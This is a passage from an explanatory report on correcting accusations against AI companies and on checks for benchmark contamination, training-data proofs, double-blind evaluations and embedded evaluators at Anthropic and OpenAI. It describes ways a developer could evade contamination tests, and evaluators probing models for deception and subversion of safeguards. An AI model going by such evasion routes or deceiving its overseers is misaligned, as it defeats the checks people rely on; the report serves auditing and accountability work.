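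| What John had supposedly done | Change without a retraction | Change after a retraction |
|---|---|---|
| Had an affair with his best friend's wife | –0.74 | –0.15 |
| Kicked his dog in the head | –1.51 | –0.31 |
| Cut down his neighbours' tree | –0.69 | +0.08 |

Only the remaining effect of the dog story was statistically significant, so Mickelberg and colleagues described their evidence as mixed. But the affair and dog stories both had about a fifth of their original damage left after the correction. A fifth of a small effect is hard to detect with 100 people in each group. The lasting effect may therefore be real but small, and the tree result may be chance. When the researchers combined all three experiments, they could neither establish nor rule out a lasting effect.

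An experiment on scientific misconduct is closer to the FrontierMath dispute. In *Does Exonerating an Accused Researcher Restore the Researcher's Credibility?*, Greitemeyer and Sagioglou (2015) told participants that a university ethics committee had demanded the retraction of a psychologist's article. On a scale from –5 to +5, their average attitude towards him was –0.16. It rose to +1.85 when they learned that the allegations were unfounded, which was no worse than the +1.63 average among people who had never heard them. A second study, with an invented researcher, produced a similar result. Greitemeyer and Sagioglou had expected some of the damage to remain.

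The exoneration in the first study was false. The article was real, and its author had asked the journal to retract it because the data were invalid. The participants, who learned this at the end, had believed a clear verdict they couldn't check. A correction can therefore be very persuasive without being true, and an experiment that measures how far people's beliefs move towards a correction doesn't show that they are reasoning well.

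Mickelberg and colleagues suggest that the effect of a retracted accusation lasts longer if the accusation fits what people already think of the accused's group. Participants may have expected dishonesty from a politician, especially one from the other party, but not from John. The researchers proposed this explanation after the fact and didn't test it in their experiments. If it is right, AI companies are in a worse position than John, because most Americans already have little confidence in them.

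People also draw conclusions from an accusation, and they can keep these after they stop believing it. In *Why Corrections (Partly) Fail*, by Van Huijstee, Vermeulen and colleagues (2026), participants read a news story about an invented fraud, and some then read a correction. The correction reduced belief in the fraud more than it improved opinions of the accused person's character. A second study with several kinds of correction had the same result. Someone who reads about a fraud decides that the culprit is greedy or dishonest, and a correction that only denies the fraud doesn't address that judgment. A person could similarly accept that OpenAI never cloned Johansson's voice but still think the company takes whatever it wants, an idea they formed when they believed the accusation.

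### Accusations against companies

There is less research on companies, but the results are similar. For *Familiarity backfire effects?*, Nibat, Trendel and colleagues (2026) ran five studies with 4,337 people, who read false claims about brands, some with a fact-checker's label attached. The labels reduced belief in the claims immediately and after a delay, and labels that called a claim false worked better than those that called it disputed. But reading a false claim also lowered people's opinion of the brand, and the labels only partly restored it. Labels helped unknown brands more than famous ones, which suggests they would help a company as well known as OpenAI less.

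The researchers were looking for a backfire effect, in which a correction strengthens belief in a claim by repeating it. This could happen in theory because people tend to believe a claim more if they have seen it before. In a pilot survey of 301 managers, 69% had heard of this danger, and on average they were quite worried about it. In all five studies, however, the correction's label lowered belief at least as much as repeating the claim raised it. A company that stays silent for fear of spreading an accusation is probably making a mistake, at least if many people have already heard it.

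Corrections seem to work better when they damage a company's reputation. *Debunking the corporate paint shop* describes an experiment in which 657 British participants saw an advertisement from an invented clothing company boasting of good works such as protecting the environment. Half of them then received a debunking, which reversed the advertisement's persuasive effect. Dian van Huijstee's doctoral research likewise found that false accusations are harder to correct than flattering falsehoods, according to VU Amsterdam's *Misinformation leaves lasting impression even after correction* (2026).

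Some of this asymmetry is reasonable. When an advertisement is debunked, readers learn that the company misled them, whereas a debunked accusation shows only that the company didn't do one particular bad thing. Epoch's 10% score for o3 corrected an advertisement, and the Sky casting records corrected an accusation. The score therefore probably reduced trust in OpenAI more than the records restored it, even among people who weighed both fairly, but nobody appears to have measured either effect.

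### When a lower opinion is not a mistake

In the warehouse experiment, the researchers decided that the closet was empty, so anyone who blamed the paint was wrong. Real corrections are seldom so conclusive, so a careful reader shouldn't always return to the opinion they held before reading the corrected claim.

In the invented example about the cloned voice, belief in the company's guilt rose from 10% to 50% after the accusation and fell to 25% after the correction. A psychologist would record a persistence effect of 15 points. But suppose the correction was only three times as likely to appear if the company was innocent as if it was guilty, perhaps because the company had supplied the documents. By Bayes' rule, even odds of guilt then become 1 to 3, or 25%, so the group believes exactly what the evidence supports.

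Cohen and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that this also happens in experiments. The continued influence effect was much larger among participants who said they didn't believe the correction. Excluding participants who had forgotten the correction made no difference. Distrusting a correction can be a mistake, but it is different from accepting a correction and then failing to use it.

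A lower opinion can also rest on facts that nobody has corrected. Someone who drops the cloning claim but still thinks less of OpenAI for approaching Johansson twice has made no mistake, since OpenAI confirmed both approaches. People can disagree about how bad the second approach was, because companies often ask actors to reconsider, but the casting records don't refute the objection.

Similarly, a critic who stops believing that o3 had memorised the FrontierMath answers can still hold the hidden funding against OpenAI and Epoch. The hidden funding is a good reason to doubt that either would voluntarily disclose an awkward arrangement, but a much weaker reason to think that OpenAI's later scores are fake.

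One way to test whether a false claim still affects someone after a correction is to compare their opinion with what they would think if they had never heard the claim but knew everything else. For Sky, they would know about the actress hired in June, the two approaches and Altman's "her" post, but not the cloning theory. If a critic thinks worse of OpenAI than they would with only that knowledge, the false claim is probably still affecting them. People would struggle to test themselves this way because they can't easily tell where each of their impressions came from. Researchers could do it properly by giving one group only the facts, and another group the facts, the cloning claim and its correction. Nobody appears to have done this for either dispute.

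False impressions that favour a company can also outlast a correction. Someone who has read about Epoch's lower score for o3 may still remember o3 as the model that solved a quarter of FrontierMath.

### What makes a correction work

The best-supported advice is to give people another explanation. OpenAI could do this for the cloning claim by pointing to a real actress. It had no comparable answer to the suspicion that it had chosen her because she sounded like Johansson. The alternative, that the casting team simply liked her voice, is less satisfying and harder to document. There was a good explanation for o3's lower score when Epoch tested it on FrontierMath, but readers had to put it together from pieces supplied by several organisations.

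Corrections also work better when they explain why a claim is false. Van Huijstee found this, and so did a study reported in the University of Georgia's *Employees may be best defense for misinformation*. In that study, a company that explained why claims about it were wrong gained credibility and suffered less reputational damage. Nat McAleese's denial over FrontierMath included some explanation of this kind. The layout of a correction seems to matter much less, as Swire-Thompson, Cook and colleagues (2021) found in *Correction format has a limited role when debunking misinformation*.

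*Corrections of Scientific Misinformation are Impacted by Source Traits* describes an experiment in which people believed a correction more if it came from someone with expertise and integrity. A correction from an outsider with nothing to gain therefore helps an accused company more than one from its own spokesman. The Washington Post came close to being such an outsider in the Sky dispute. It had no interest in clearing OpenAI, but OpenAI had chosen which documents the newspaper saw. The FrontierMath dispute had no comparable outsider in its first weeks. Epoch knew the most, but it had taken OpenAI's money and was defending its own conduct.

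Walter and Tukachinsky found that corrections work especially well when they come from whoever made the false claim. Something similar happened on LessWrong, where the contractor who had passed on the rumour about "validation" accepted that this was a mistake if McAleese was telling the truth. In the Sky dispute, the cloning theory came from many people on social media, so no single person could withdraw it. Johansson hadn't made that claim, but her complaint made it seem more credible, and Walter and Tukachinsky found that false claims are harder to correct when the original source is credible.

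Delay and repetition also weaken corrections, according to the same meta-analysis. OpenAI responded far faster over Sky than over FrontierMath. But people like to retell a story about a film star's complaint, and journalists were still doing so in 2026. Most of them didn't mention the other actress, so their readers saw the accusation again without its correction. FrontierMath interests far fewer people, so its slower corrections may have had less repetition to overcome.

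## Checks that can settle a specific accusation

An accused company's denials persuade few people who already distrust it. Independent evidence can persuade more of them, but only if it bears on the claim in dispute. The voice analysis of Sky measured how alike two voices sounded, but much of the argument was about what OpenAI had intended. Epoch's 10% score for o3 was a valid measurement, but of a different model from the one OpenAI had announced.

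The accusation that OpenAI cheated on FrontierMath is too broad to check. An investigator first has to break it into claims that a single piece of evidence could confirm or refute.

| Question | Evidence that would answer it | Who holds it | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| When did the company make this decision? | A contract or memo that outsiders can date | The company and the other party | Whether it had decided informally before that, and why |
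| Did the model train on this text? | A search of all its training data | The developer | Rewritten versions, and anything learned from another model |
| Is this score real? | A test by someone else on problems the developer hasn't seen | The test's maker has the problems, the developer has the model | Whether customers get the same model |
| Did the developer use the test to guide its work? | A log of every time it ran the test | The developer | Runs that nobody logged |
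| Is the model on sale the one that set the score? | A comparison of the two models' files and settings | The developer | How much any difference matters |
| Whose voice is this? | The actor's contract and natural voice | The company, the actor and the agent | Whether the company chose the actor for a resemblance |
| Did the company want the resemblance? | Casting notes, private messages and sworn testimony | The company and its staff | Spoken remarks and private motives |

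The company holds at least part of the evidence in every row. Most checks therefore need its cooperation, which is easier to get before anyone has accused it.

### Fixing a record in advance

A company can edit its own files, so a memo dated June 2023 proves little if nobody outside saw it until May 2024. A cryptographic hash solves this problem with little effort. It turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint, which is always 64 characters long with SHA-256, a common version. The fingerprint for the word "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and the one for "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Anyone who runs the calculation on the same file gets the same result, but nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same fingerprint.

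Suppose OpenAI had wanted to prove when it hired the Sky actress without naming her. In June 2023 it could have added a long random number to a copy of her contract, computed the fingerprint, and printed it in a newspaper. A year later it could have shown the file to a judge, who would repeat the calculation. A match would prove that this exact contract existed when the newspaper came out. The random number protects her identity. Without it, if the file held little more than a name, anyone could compute fingerprints for a few thousand actresses and look for the one that matched.

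A fingerprint doesn't show that a file's contents are true. A company could also publish fingerprints of ten memos, each giving a different reason for the same decision, and later reveal only the most flattering memo. Readers need to know how many fingerprints the company published and what happened to the others.

Anthropic uses this method for software flaws it has found but can't yet describe publicly. Its disclosure dashboard lists a fingerprint for each one. But the "date committed" beside it comes from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day the fingerprint appeared, so a sceptic should go by the day it appeared.

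The method also works for large archives. *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020) proposes combining the fingerprints of all a developer's training records in pairs, and repeating this with the results until one fingerprint remains, which the developer signs. The developer can later reveal a single record, along with the few fingerprints needed to connect it to the signed one, and keep the other records secret. For a million records, about 20 fingerprints are needed.

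### Looking for test problems in a model

The most direct test for contamination is to search the training data. *Infini-gram mini* (2025), which describes a tool for searching very large collections of text, cuts each test problem into overlapping 50-character pieces and counts how many appear in the collection. It labels a problem "clean" if fewer than 20% of the pieces appear and "dirty" if at least 80% do. Outsiders can run this search only if the developer publishes its data. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out that text matching also becomes less reliable when someone has reworded the problems.

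A tester without the data can give the model the beginning of a problem and see whether it produces the rest word for word. *How Much Is Left Matters* (Anand, 2026) measured how often this test goes wrong, using seven downloadable models and 60 recent problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. The models never completed a problem exactly when given 40% or 60% of it, but they did so 8.6% of the time when given 80%. The rate was still 6.2% for the 2026 problems alone, which are newer than all seven models. Many AIME problems end with a short request such as "Find m+n", which a model can guess.

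The test can also miss contamination. Earlier researchers had found that the model Qwen2.5-Math-7B could exactly complete 54.6% of the problems in MATH-500, a well-known mathematics benchmark, from the first 60% of each. Yet another developer's model built from it could recall almost none of them. That model may have lost the ability to recite the problems while still benefiting from having seen them, though Anand doesn't claim to have proved this. So although exact completion from 60% of a problem is strong evidence of contamination, failure to complete it is only weak evidence that a model is clean.

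Other methods examine the probabilities a model assigns to each word. One of them, dataset inference, compares how well the model predicts the suspect problems with how well it predicts similar ones it has never seen. In *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026) tried three statistical methods on 25 models and got the right answer in 201 of 335 cases (60%). That total counts inconclusive results as failures and mixes easy cases with hard ones, so it doesn't give the error rate of any particular method.

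In their tests of OLMo 2, a family of models with public training data, dataset inference flagged the training portions of three benchmarks at all three model sizes, but the developers had trained on only one of those benchmarks. A flag on those portions was useless as evidence because it appeared whether or not the accusation was true. The false flags probably arose because a benchmark's training and test portions differ in style or difficulty, and the method counted that difference as a sign of memorization. With medical models, the method missed every case of training on one set of exam questions.

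A simpler statistical test checks whether a model predicts a benchmark's problems better in their published order than in random orders. If the model has never seen the benchmark file, the published order has only a 1 in 100 chance of beating 99 random shuffles. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) describes this test as having provable control over false alarms. But the test would not catch a developer that shuffled the problems before training.

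Even a well-behaved test can be too weak for the job. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, give a formula for the smallest share of contaminated problems that a test is likely to notice:

smallest share ≈ 2.486 / (e × √m)

Here m is the number of problems, and e is the difference between the test's average scores for seen and unseen problems, in standard deviations. The 2.486 comes from allowing a 5% false alarm rate and aiming to catch 80% of real cases. With 300 problems and an e of 0.5, the smallest detectable share is about 29%. If a developer had trained on a fifth of a benchmark that size, the test would quite possibly find nothing.

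The formula is only a rough guide. When Shihab and colleagues used it to choose the number of problems, the tests missed their target in all nine settings that had passed their validity checks. Simulating the exact test beforehand worked better. A result of "no evidence of contamination" means little unless the tester has worked out how much contamination the test could have found.

### Marker strings, wrong answers and fresh problems

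Benchmark makers can also prepare evidence in advance by marking their files. BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks, includes a unique string of characters in its files so that developers can recognise and remove them. Other benchmarks copied the idea. According to the LessWrong post *reasons to care about canary strings*, several leading models, including GPT-4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, have nonetheless reproduced such a string.

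That shows the string got into their training data, but the test problems may not have, because people also quote these strings in blog posts about AI testing. Google looks for the benchmark questions themselves instead of filtering by the string. A missing string doesn't prove innocence either, since a developer can delete the marker and keep the problems.

A wrong answer in the key would be a better marker, because FrontierMath's answers are mostly large numbers and a model that gave the same wrong number would appear to have been trained on the key. Epoch's original key had many errors, so Epoch could still run this test by comparing how often OpenAI's older models and their competitors gave the old wrong answers. The comparison is needed because a model could make some of the same mistakes independently. Some of the errors may also have been in the wording of a problem rather than its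 answer. The corrections raised every model's score, which is mild evidence against wholesale memorisation, because a model that had memorised the old key would have lost points wherever the answer changed.

Testers can also check whether a model scores lower on new problems than on old ones, much as Epoch compared shared and held-out problems. The new problems must be as hard as the old ones and must not closely resemble problems already published. Anand notes that similar versions of several 2025 AIME problems were online before the contest.

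A small drop in score on unseen problems doesn't prove that a model wasn't trained on the others. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) reports that training on duplicates of some of a benchmark's problems improved scores on other problems from the same benchmark. Training on the problems a developer has seen could therefore raise its model's score on the held-out ones too, leaving little gap between the two. This is another reason for caution about FrontierMath's held-out results.

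### Testing a secret model with secret problems

To run a private test, either the test's maker sends its problems to the developer's servers, where the developer can keep them, or the developer hands over the model and risks its most valuable property. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains how secure hardware can avoid both risks.

The test runs in an enclave, a protected part of a computer whose memory the chip encrypts so that even the machine's owner can't read it. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip, which the chip uses to derive a private signing key. When the enclave starts, the chip computes a hash of the software inside and signs it. The developer and the tester each check that the signature came from a genuine chip and that the hash matches software they have agreed to. Once both are satisfied, the developer sends its model and the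 tester sends its problems over encrypted connections. The enclave runs the test, releases the agreed results and shuts down, which destroys the key to its memory.

The developer also has to supply the code that runs its model, which may contain trade secrets. The tester needs to know that this code won't copy the problems and send them out. Trask and colleagues let each side hide parts of its code, while software in the enclave confirms that the hidden parts use only approved operations. For example, the hidden code could add two tables of numbers but couldn't open a network connection.

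In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced a trial in which outside groups tested one of its models, described in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026). AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with prompts about weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and other dangers, drawn from a reserve that no model had ever processed. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a separate test with its own prompts. Software from OpenMined, another nonprofit, coordinated the trial. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither tester saw the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), and Google did not see the prompts or the responses.

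This improved on a 2024 pilot by Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute. That test took under two hours to run, but *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) explains that the pilot's model, GPT-2, and biology questions were already public.

Trask and colleagues put the extra computing at under 5%. They took that figure from NVIDIA, which makes the chips, rather than from their own measurements. They gave no price for the trial. They thought the main obstacle was now the human work of legal agreements and code review.

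The trial still required a lot of trust in Google. AVERI accepted that it couldn't inspect all the code that ran Gemini, because replacing Google's proprietary parts would have taken too much engineering. An enclave protects its users as long as the cloud provider and the chip maker don't conspire against them. In this trial, Google was both the cloud provider and the model's owner, and its services signed and verified the report on what the enclave was running. A determined sceptic would want the next trial to run on another company's computers.

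Enclaves can also have ordinary security flaws. The security company Trail of Bits found 28 problems, eight of them severe, in a WhatsApp service that uses similar hardware (*What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference*, 2026). The Gemini trial was also limited to a single graphics chip, whereas the largest models need many working together. Trask and colleagues name this as their next step.

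Keeping test problems secret doesn't stop a developer from publishing only its best result. One leading laboratory tested 27 private versions of a model on Chatbot Arena, later renamed LM Arena, then published the top scorer. It could do the same with an enclave unless the tester insisted on publishing every run.

### Proving what a model trained on

Contamination tests check a finished model for traces of test problems. Some researchers want developers to produce evidence during training. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) introduced the term "Proof-of-Training-Data" for any procedure that lets a developer convince a verifier of which data produced a model.

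One approach is to repeat parts of the training. The developer saves a copy of the model at regular intervals and records the data used between copies. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) describes how a verifier picks some of these intervals, reruns the training from the copy saved at the start of each, and checks whether the result matches the copy saved at the end.

Suppose a developer uses undeclared data in k steps of training, and the verifier checks each step with probability p. The chance of missing all of them is

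(1 − p)ᵏ

If the verifier checks 1% of steps, a developer that cheats in 300 of them has about a 5% chance of escaping detection, while one that cheats in a single step has a 99% chance. All of FrontierMath could fit into a single step of a large training run, although a model would be unlikely to learn its 300 answers from seeing them once.

*Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) warns that the developer could also train a model on the forbidden data first, then present it as the untrained starting point. One defence is for the developer to commit in advance to the random seed, a number that determines the random choices in training, so that a verifier can regenerate the starting point.

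Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, have made this kind of check possible with far fewer computing resources. Their software records a compact fingerprint of the model and the data at each training step and replays a small sample of steps. A verifier can then check whether a particular text was in the training data. In their main tests with several chips, training took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory. Checking 1% of steps caught nearly every attempt to add enough data to matter.

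Their largest model had about 2 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model, while the largest commercial models have passed a trillion. The system also assumes the developer can't tamper with a scrambled program that signs the record. It doesn't cover companies that let customers use a model without publishing its weights or data, which is how OpenAI sells its leading models.

A zero-knowledge proof, which lets anyone verify mathematically that a calculation followed stated rules without seeing the private data behind it, could help such a company. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a developer could cryptographically commit to its training data and weights, prove that the data produced the weights, and later answer an auditor's questions about either.

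The difficulty is computing time. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that proving one small training step on models of 3 to 13 billion parameters takes two to four minutes, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. At that ratio, three months of training would take 250 years to prove on the same equipment. Proving a model's answers is much closer to practical use. One system needed almost 15 minutes to prove a single pass through a 13-billion-parameter model, but a company has since reported proving 53 tokens (short pieces of text) a second for a model more than twice that size.

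Even a perfect record of training data wouldn't settle every argument about contamination. A verifier could use it to confirm that the exact text of a problem was absent, but the data might still include a reworded version. The model might also have learned from the output of another model that was trained on the problem. To rule that out, the verifier would need the other model's training record too.

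### Intentions, and tests chosen after the accusation

The best evidence of why somebody made a decision is usually what people wrote at the time. Even a full search of OpenAI's casting messages couldn't rule out a spoken request, but the result would be more convincing if both sides agreed beforehand whose messages to search, which dates to cover and which words to look for.

Agreement beforehand also matters for statistical tests. If a critic tries ten independent contamination tests on a clean model, and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is

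1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

A critic can run ten tests, publish the one that supports the accusation and leave out the other nine, and a company can choose a test too weak to find anything. Either result may be accurate, but readers can't judge it without knowing what else was tried.

The usual remedy is to write down the test, the threshold and what each possible result would mean before anyone sees the data. Anand did this with four predictions about the completion test and reported that one had failed. In a dispute, the accuser and the company could both sign such a document and publish its fingerprint. Either side would then find it harder to dismiss an unfavorable result.

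### How OpenAI and Epoch could have made the o3 score checkable

Much of what OpenAI and Epoch needed was available in 2024. That February, *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (2024) suggested comparing models on a private benchmark and publishing only the benchmark's hash. In March, *TRUCE* (2024) described how a trusted third party or secure hardware could be used to run a private test on a private model. Secure hardware wasn't ready for a model as demanding as o3, but a simpler plan would have worked.

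1. Before Epoch delivered any problems, the two organisations would have published their agreement. It would have named OpenAI as the sponsor, listed what the company could see, and banned it from training on the problems or using them to guide development.
2. Epoch would have chosen 50 of the 300 problems at random and kept both the problems and their solutions from OpenAI. It would have published a fingerprint of the full set, marked to show which 50 it had kept back.
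3. Once o3 was final, OpenAI would have published a fingerprint of its weights, and a description of how much computing and what software the model would use in the test.
4. Epoch would then have sent the 50 problems to o3 for the first time, marked the answers itself, and run the other 250 under the same conditions.
5. On 20 December, OpenAI would have announced both scores, the number of runs and the computing used, next to competitors' scores with similar resources where possible.

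Fifty problems would have been enough to support the main claim. A model with a true success rate of 2% would solve about one of them, while a model at 25% would solve 12 or 13, a gap too large to be luck. Fifty would have been less useful for detecting a modest unfair advantage. With o3 at around 25%, the difference between its scores on the shared and hidden problems would have had to be about 13 percentage points to be statistically significant. To detect smaller gaps, Epoch would have had to keep back more problems, which OpenAI might not have wanted to pay for.

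The plan would have had other drawbacks. OpenAI could have kept copies of the hidden problems once Epoch sent them to its servers, so Epoch would have needed new problems to test the next model. Unless someone could inspect the servers, Epoch would also have had to trust that they were running the model with the published fingerprint.

OpenAI doesn't seem to have opposed the most important step, creating a hidden set of problems. In a reply to *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, the LessWrong post that began the dispute, Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI wrote that OpenAI had been "fully supportive" of it. But Epoch was still finalising the set in January 2025, after the announcement. OpenAI could have waited for it, or Epoch could have held back 50 of the problems it had already finished.

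Outsiders still couldn't have been sure that OpenAI hadn't used the other 250 problems to choose between training methods. A log of every test run, with a fingerprint published each week, would have made the record hard to alter later, but it wouldn't have revealed a run that nobody logged. The released o3 would still have been weaker than the December version, but readers would have known from the first day how much computing the 25% score had required, and Epoch's 10% score in April would have surprised them much less.

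## Auditors and evaluators with access inside the companies

In the second half of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both agreed to let outside evaluators work in their offices, where they might hear about a test run that nobody logged. In an audit, an outsider examines a company's claims or conduct against a stated standard. An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor whose access inside a company is similar to an employee's. Few of the new arrangements fully meet either definition, because agreed standards barely exist and some of the evaluators have much less access than an employee.

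### What each level of access reveals

Early access lets outsiders test versions of a model that customers don't have yet, as well as the one on sale. OpenAI says that outside groups have tested early checkpoints (saved copies of a model in development) since GPT-4, and that the tests for GPT-5 covered hacking, deception and the planning of laboratory work, among other things. In the FrontierMath dispute, early access would have let Epoch test the December version of o3.

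A finished model reveals little about how the company trained it or what it did before release. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, made this argument in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), noting that tests of the final checkpoint couldn't have caught the attack on Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo stands to benefit from wider access for evaluators, but it is right about when the attack arose.

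Internal documents let an evaluator check a company's reasoning. METR (2026) read the unredacted version of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 in order to review it. An evaluator who has seen both versions can tell the public whether the redacted passages matter. In May, METR (2026) reviewed another Anthropic report, which put the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models automating research at "very low". METR didn't think the report adequately supported that conclusion, but it had seen planned changes and expected the public version to be revised along those lines.

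An evaluator who wants to know what a company's staff actually do has to talk to them and look at the company's systems, because documents record only what staff wrote down. METR did both at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October 2026, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes about fifteen interviews and a review of internal data on test scores, computing, headcount and the use of AI. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure of 1.3 or 3 wouldn't have surprised it. It also guessed that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80% of the speed-up, which would be hard to estimate from public test scores alone.

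Readers of an audit need to know how deep it went. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) proposed four levels of assurance. Their cost estimates are very rough.

| Level | Time and access | What it can detect | What it would miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks or a few months; tests of several versions of a model, and a little internal information | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps in the paperwork | Any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
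| 2. Moderate | Months; internal documents, interviews, and samples of logs and training data | Sloppy practice; favourable results picked from many | Undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3. High | Several years; all models, training data and relevant staff | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion | Several million dollars a year |
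| 4. Very high | Continuous; hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought auditors could already work at the first level and could reach the second within months. They expected the third and fourth no earlier than 2027, and only with heavy investment. They recommended the first level for all the most capable AI systems, and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

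The first two levels are better at finding mistakes than fraud, but the accusations over Sky and FrontierMath were about dishonesty. A level 1 auditor could have run o3 on FrontierMath but would have had to take OpenAI's word about the training data. A level 2 auditor would have compared the tested model with the one on sale, which might have exposed the difference between the two versions of o3 before Epoch published its 10% score. Only a level 3 auditor could have searched all the training data.

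No level of the proposed audits would have done much to settle the disputes over OpenAI's Sky voice or its advertised mathematics score. The audits cover safety and security, including misuse, models that behave in unintended ways, data theft, and social harms such as addiction to AI. They don't cover how a company cast a voice, and they cover an advertised mathematics score only if the company uses it to support a claim about safety.

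### METR at Anthropic

In *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". It said it couldn't publish everything relevant to safety because some of the information would help malicious actors or competitors. Evaluators would see that information and publish their conclusions instead.

The team has six members, and Anthropic can't veto what they publish, as Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. Anthropic supplies their equipment and workspace and can require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*.

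METR took no payment for its work between August and October, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. Anthropic pays another of its evaluators, the consulting firm Accenture. When it announced this arrangement, Anthropic said that pooled or government funding would be better, as Stanciuc (2026) noted in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*. Accenture is so large that one client's fee can hardly matter to it. The greater risk is that Accenture will want other work from Anthropic, which is why Brundage and colleagues want auditors to keep auditing strictly separate from consulting.

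METR's first results came out on 5 November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. This disagreement is some evidence of METR's independence, because an evaluator that only wanted to please Anthropic would probably have left it out.

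METR had the right to reveal that Anthropic had redacted material, and whether any finding depended significantly on what was missing. According to Bot Mutiny, METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Readers know this evidence exists but can't weigh it, so they have to trust METR where they previously had to trust Anthropic. This is an improvement because METR has much less to gain from a favourable answer, but it won't satisfy someone who distrusts both.

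### Four groups at OpenAI

OpenAI announced its own arrangements on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table sets them beside Anthropic's.

| Evaluator | What it examines | Notable terms |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks from Anthropic's models | Six people with employee-like access; no company veto |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to subvert safeguards, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
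| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward), with a second study of its monitoring planned | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own tests for deception and manipulation | Six weeks from early December; no publishing about internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some published findings |

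Altman had promised on 12 September to give independent evaluators "employee-like access". Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, wrote in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access was not comparable to an employee's. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of evaluators, since nobody had forced OpenAI to admit them, but concluded that the terms didn't meet Altman's pledge. He also thought Goodfire's role looked much like contract work. Goodfire may produce useful research, but its main readers are OpenAI's own staff, so it does little to inform outsiders.

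Apollo has complained about its terms too. Its head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*. OpenAI says Apollo gets models, training records, monitoring information, staff support and computing. These accounts could both be accurate, because a company can provide a lot of material about a narrow subject. If Apollo then found no problems, its finding would cover only that subject, but the public may well take it as a judgment of OpenAI as a whole.

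Transluce published its terms in unusual detail. It accepts no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing and provides devices and a workspace. OpenAI must approve the staff members who take part and can screen them for security problems and conflicts of interest. Transluce can ask for more access during the six weeks, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will then report what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, so the public will learn of any refusal even if it doesn't learn the reason. This is more disclosure than FrontierMath's readers got when Epoch did not reveal its sponsor.

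OpenAI can ask Transluce to redact intellectual property and other non-public information. The full findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can also hear disputes. Transluce is also barred from publishing results about internal-only models, which is a more serious limit. If it found that an unreleased model was deceiving its developers, it could tell the committee but not the public.

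Apollo's agreement handles redactions better. OpenAI can request a redaction to protect confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo called its right to publicly explain the limits of its work an essential part of the pilot.

OpenAI can also ask its assessors to delay publication. A delay is sensible when a report describes a security hole that attackers could use, but it can also keep bad news from the public until after a launch. A short, fixed limit on delays would solve most of this problem.

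### What happened when Gujarat changed how auditors were paid

The companies chose all of these evaluators. A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested how much that matters, in a setting where researchers could check whether the evaluators' findings were accurate.

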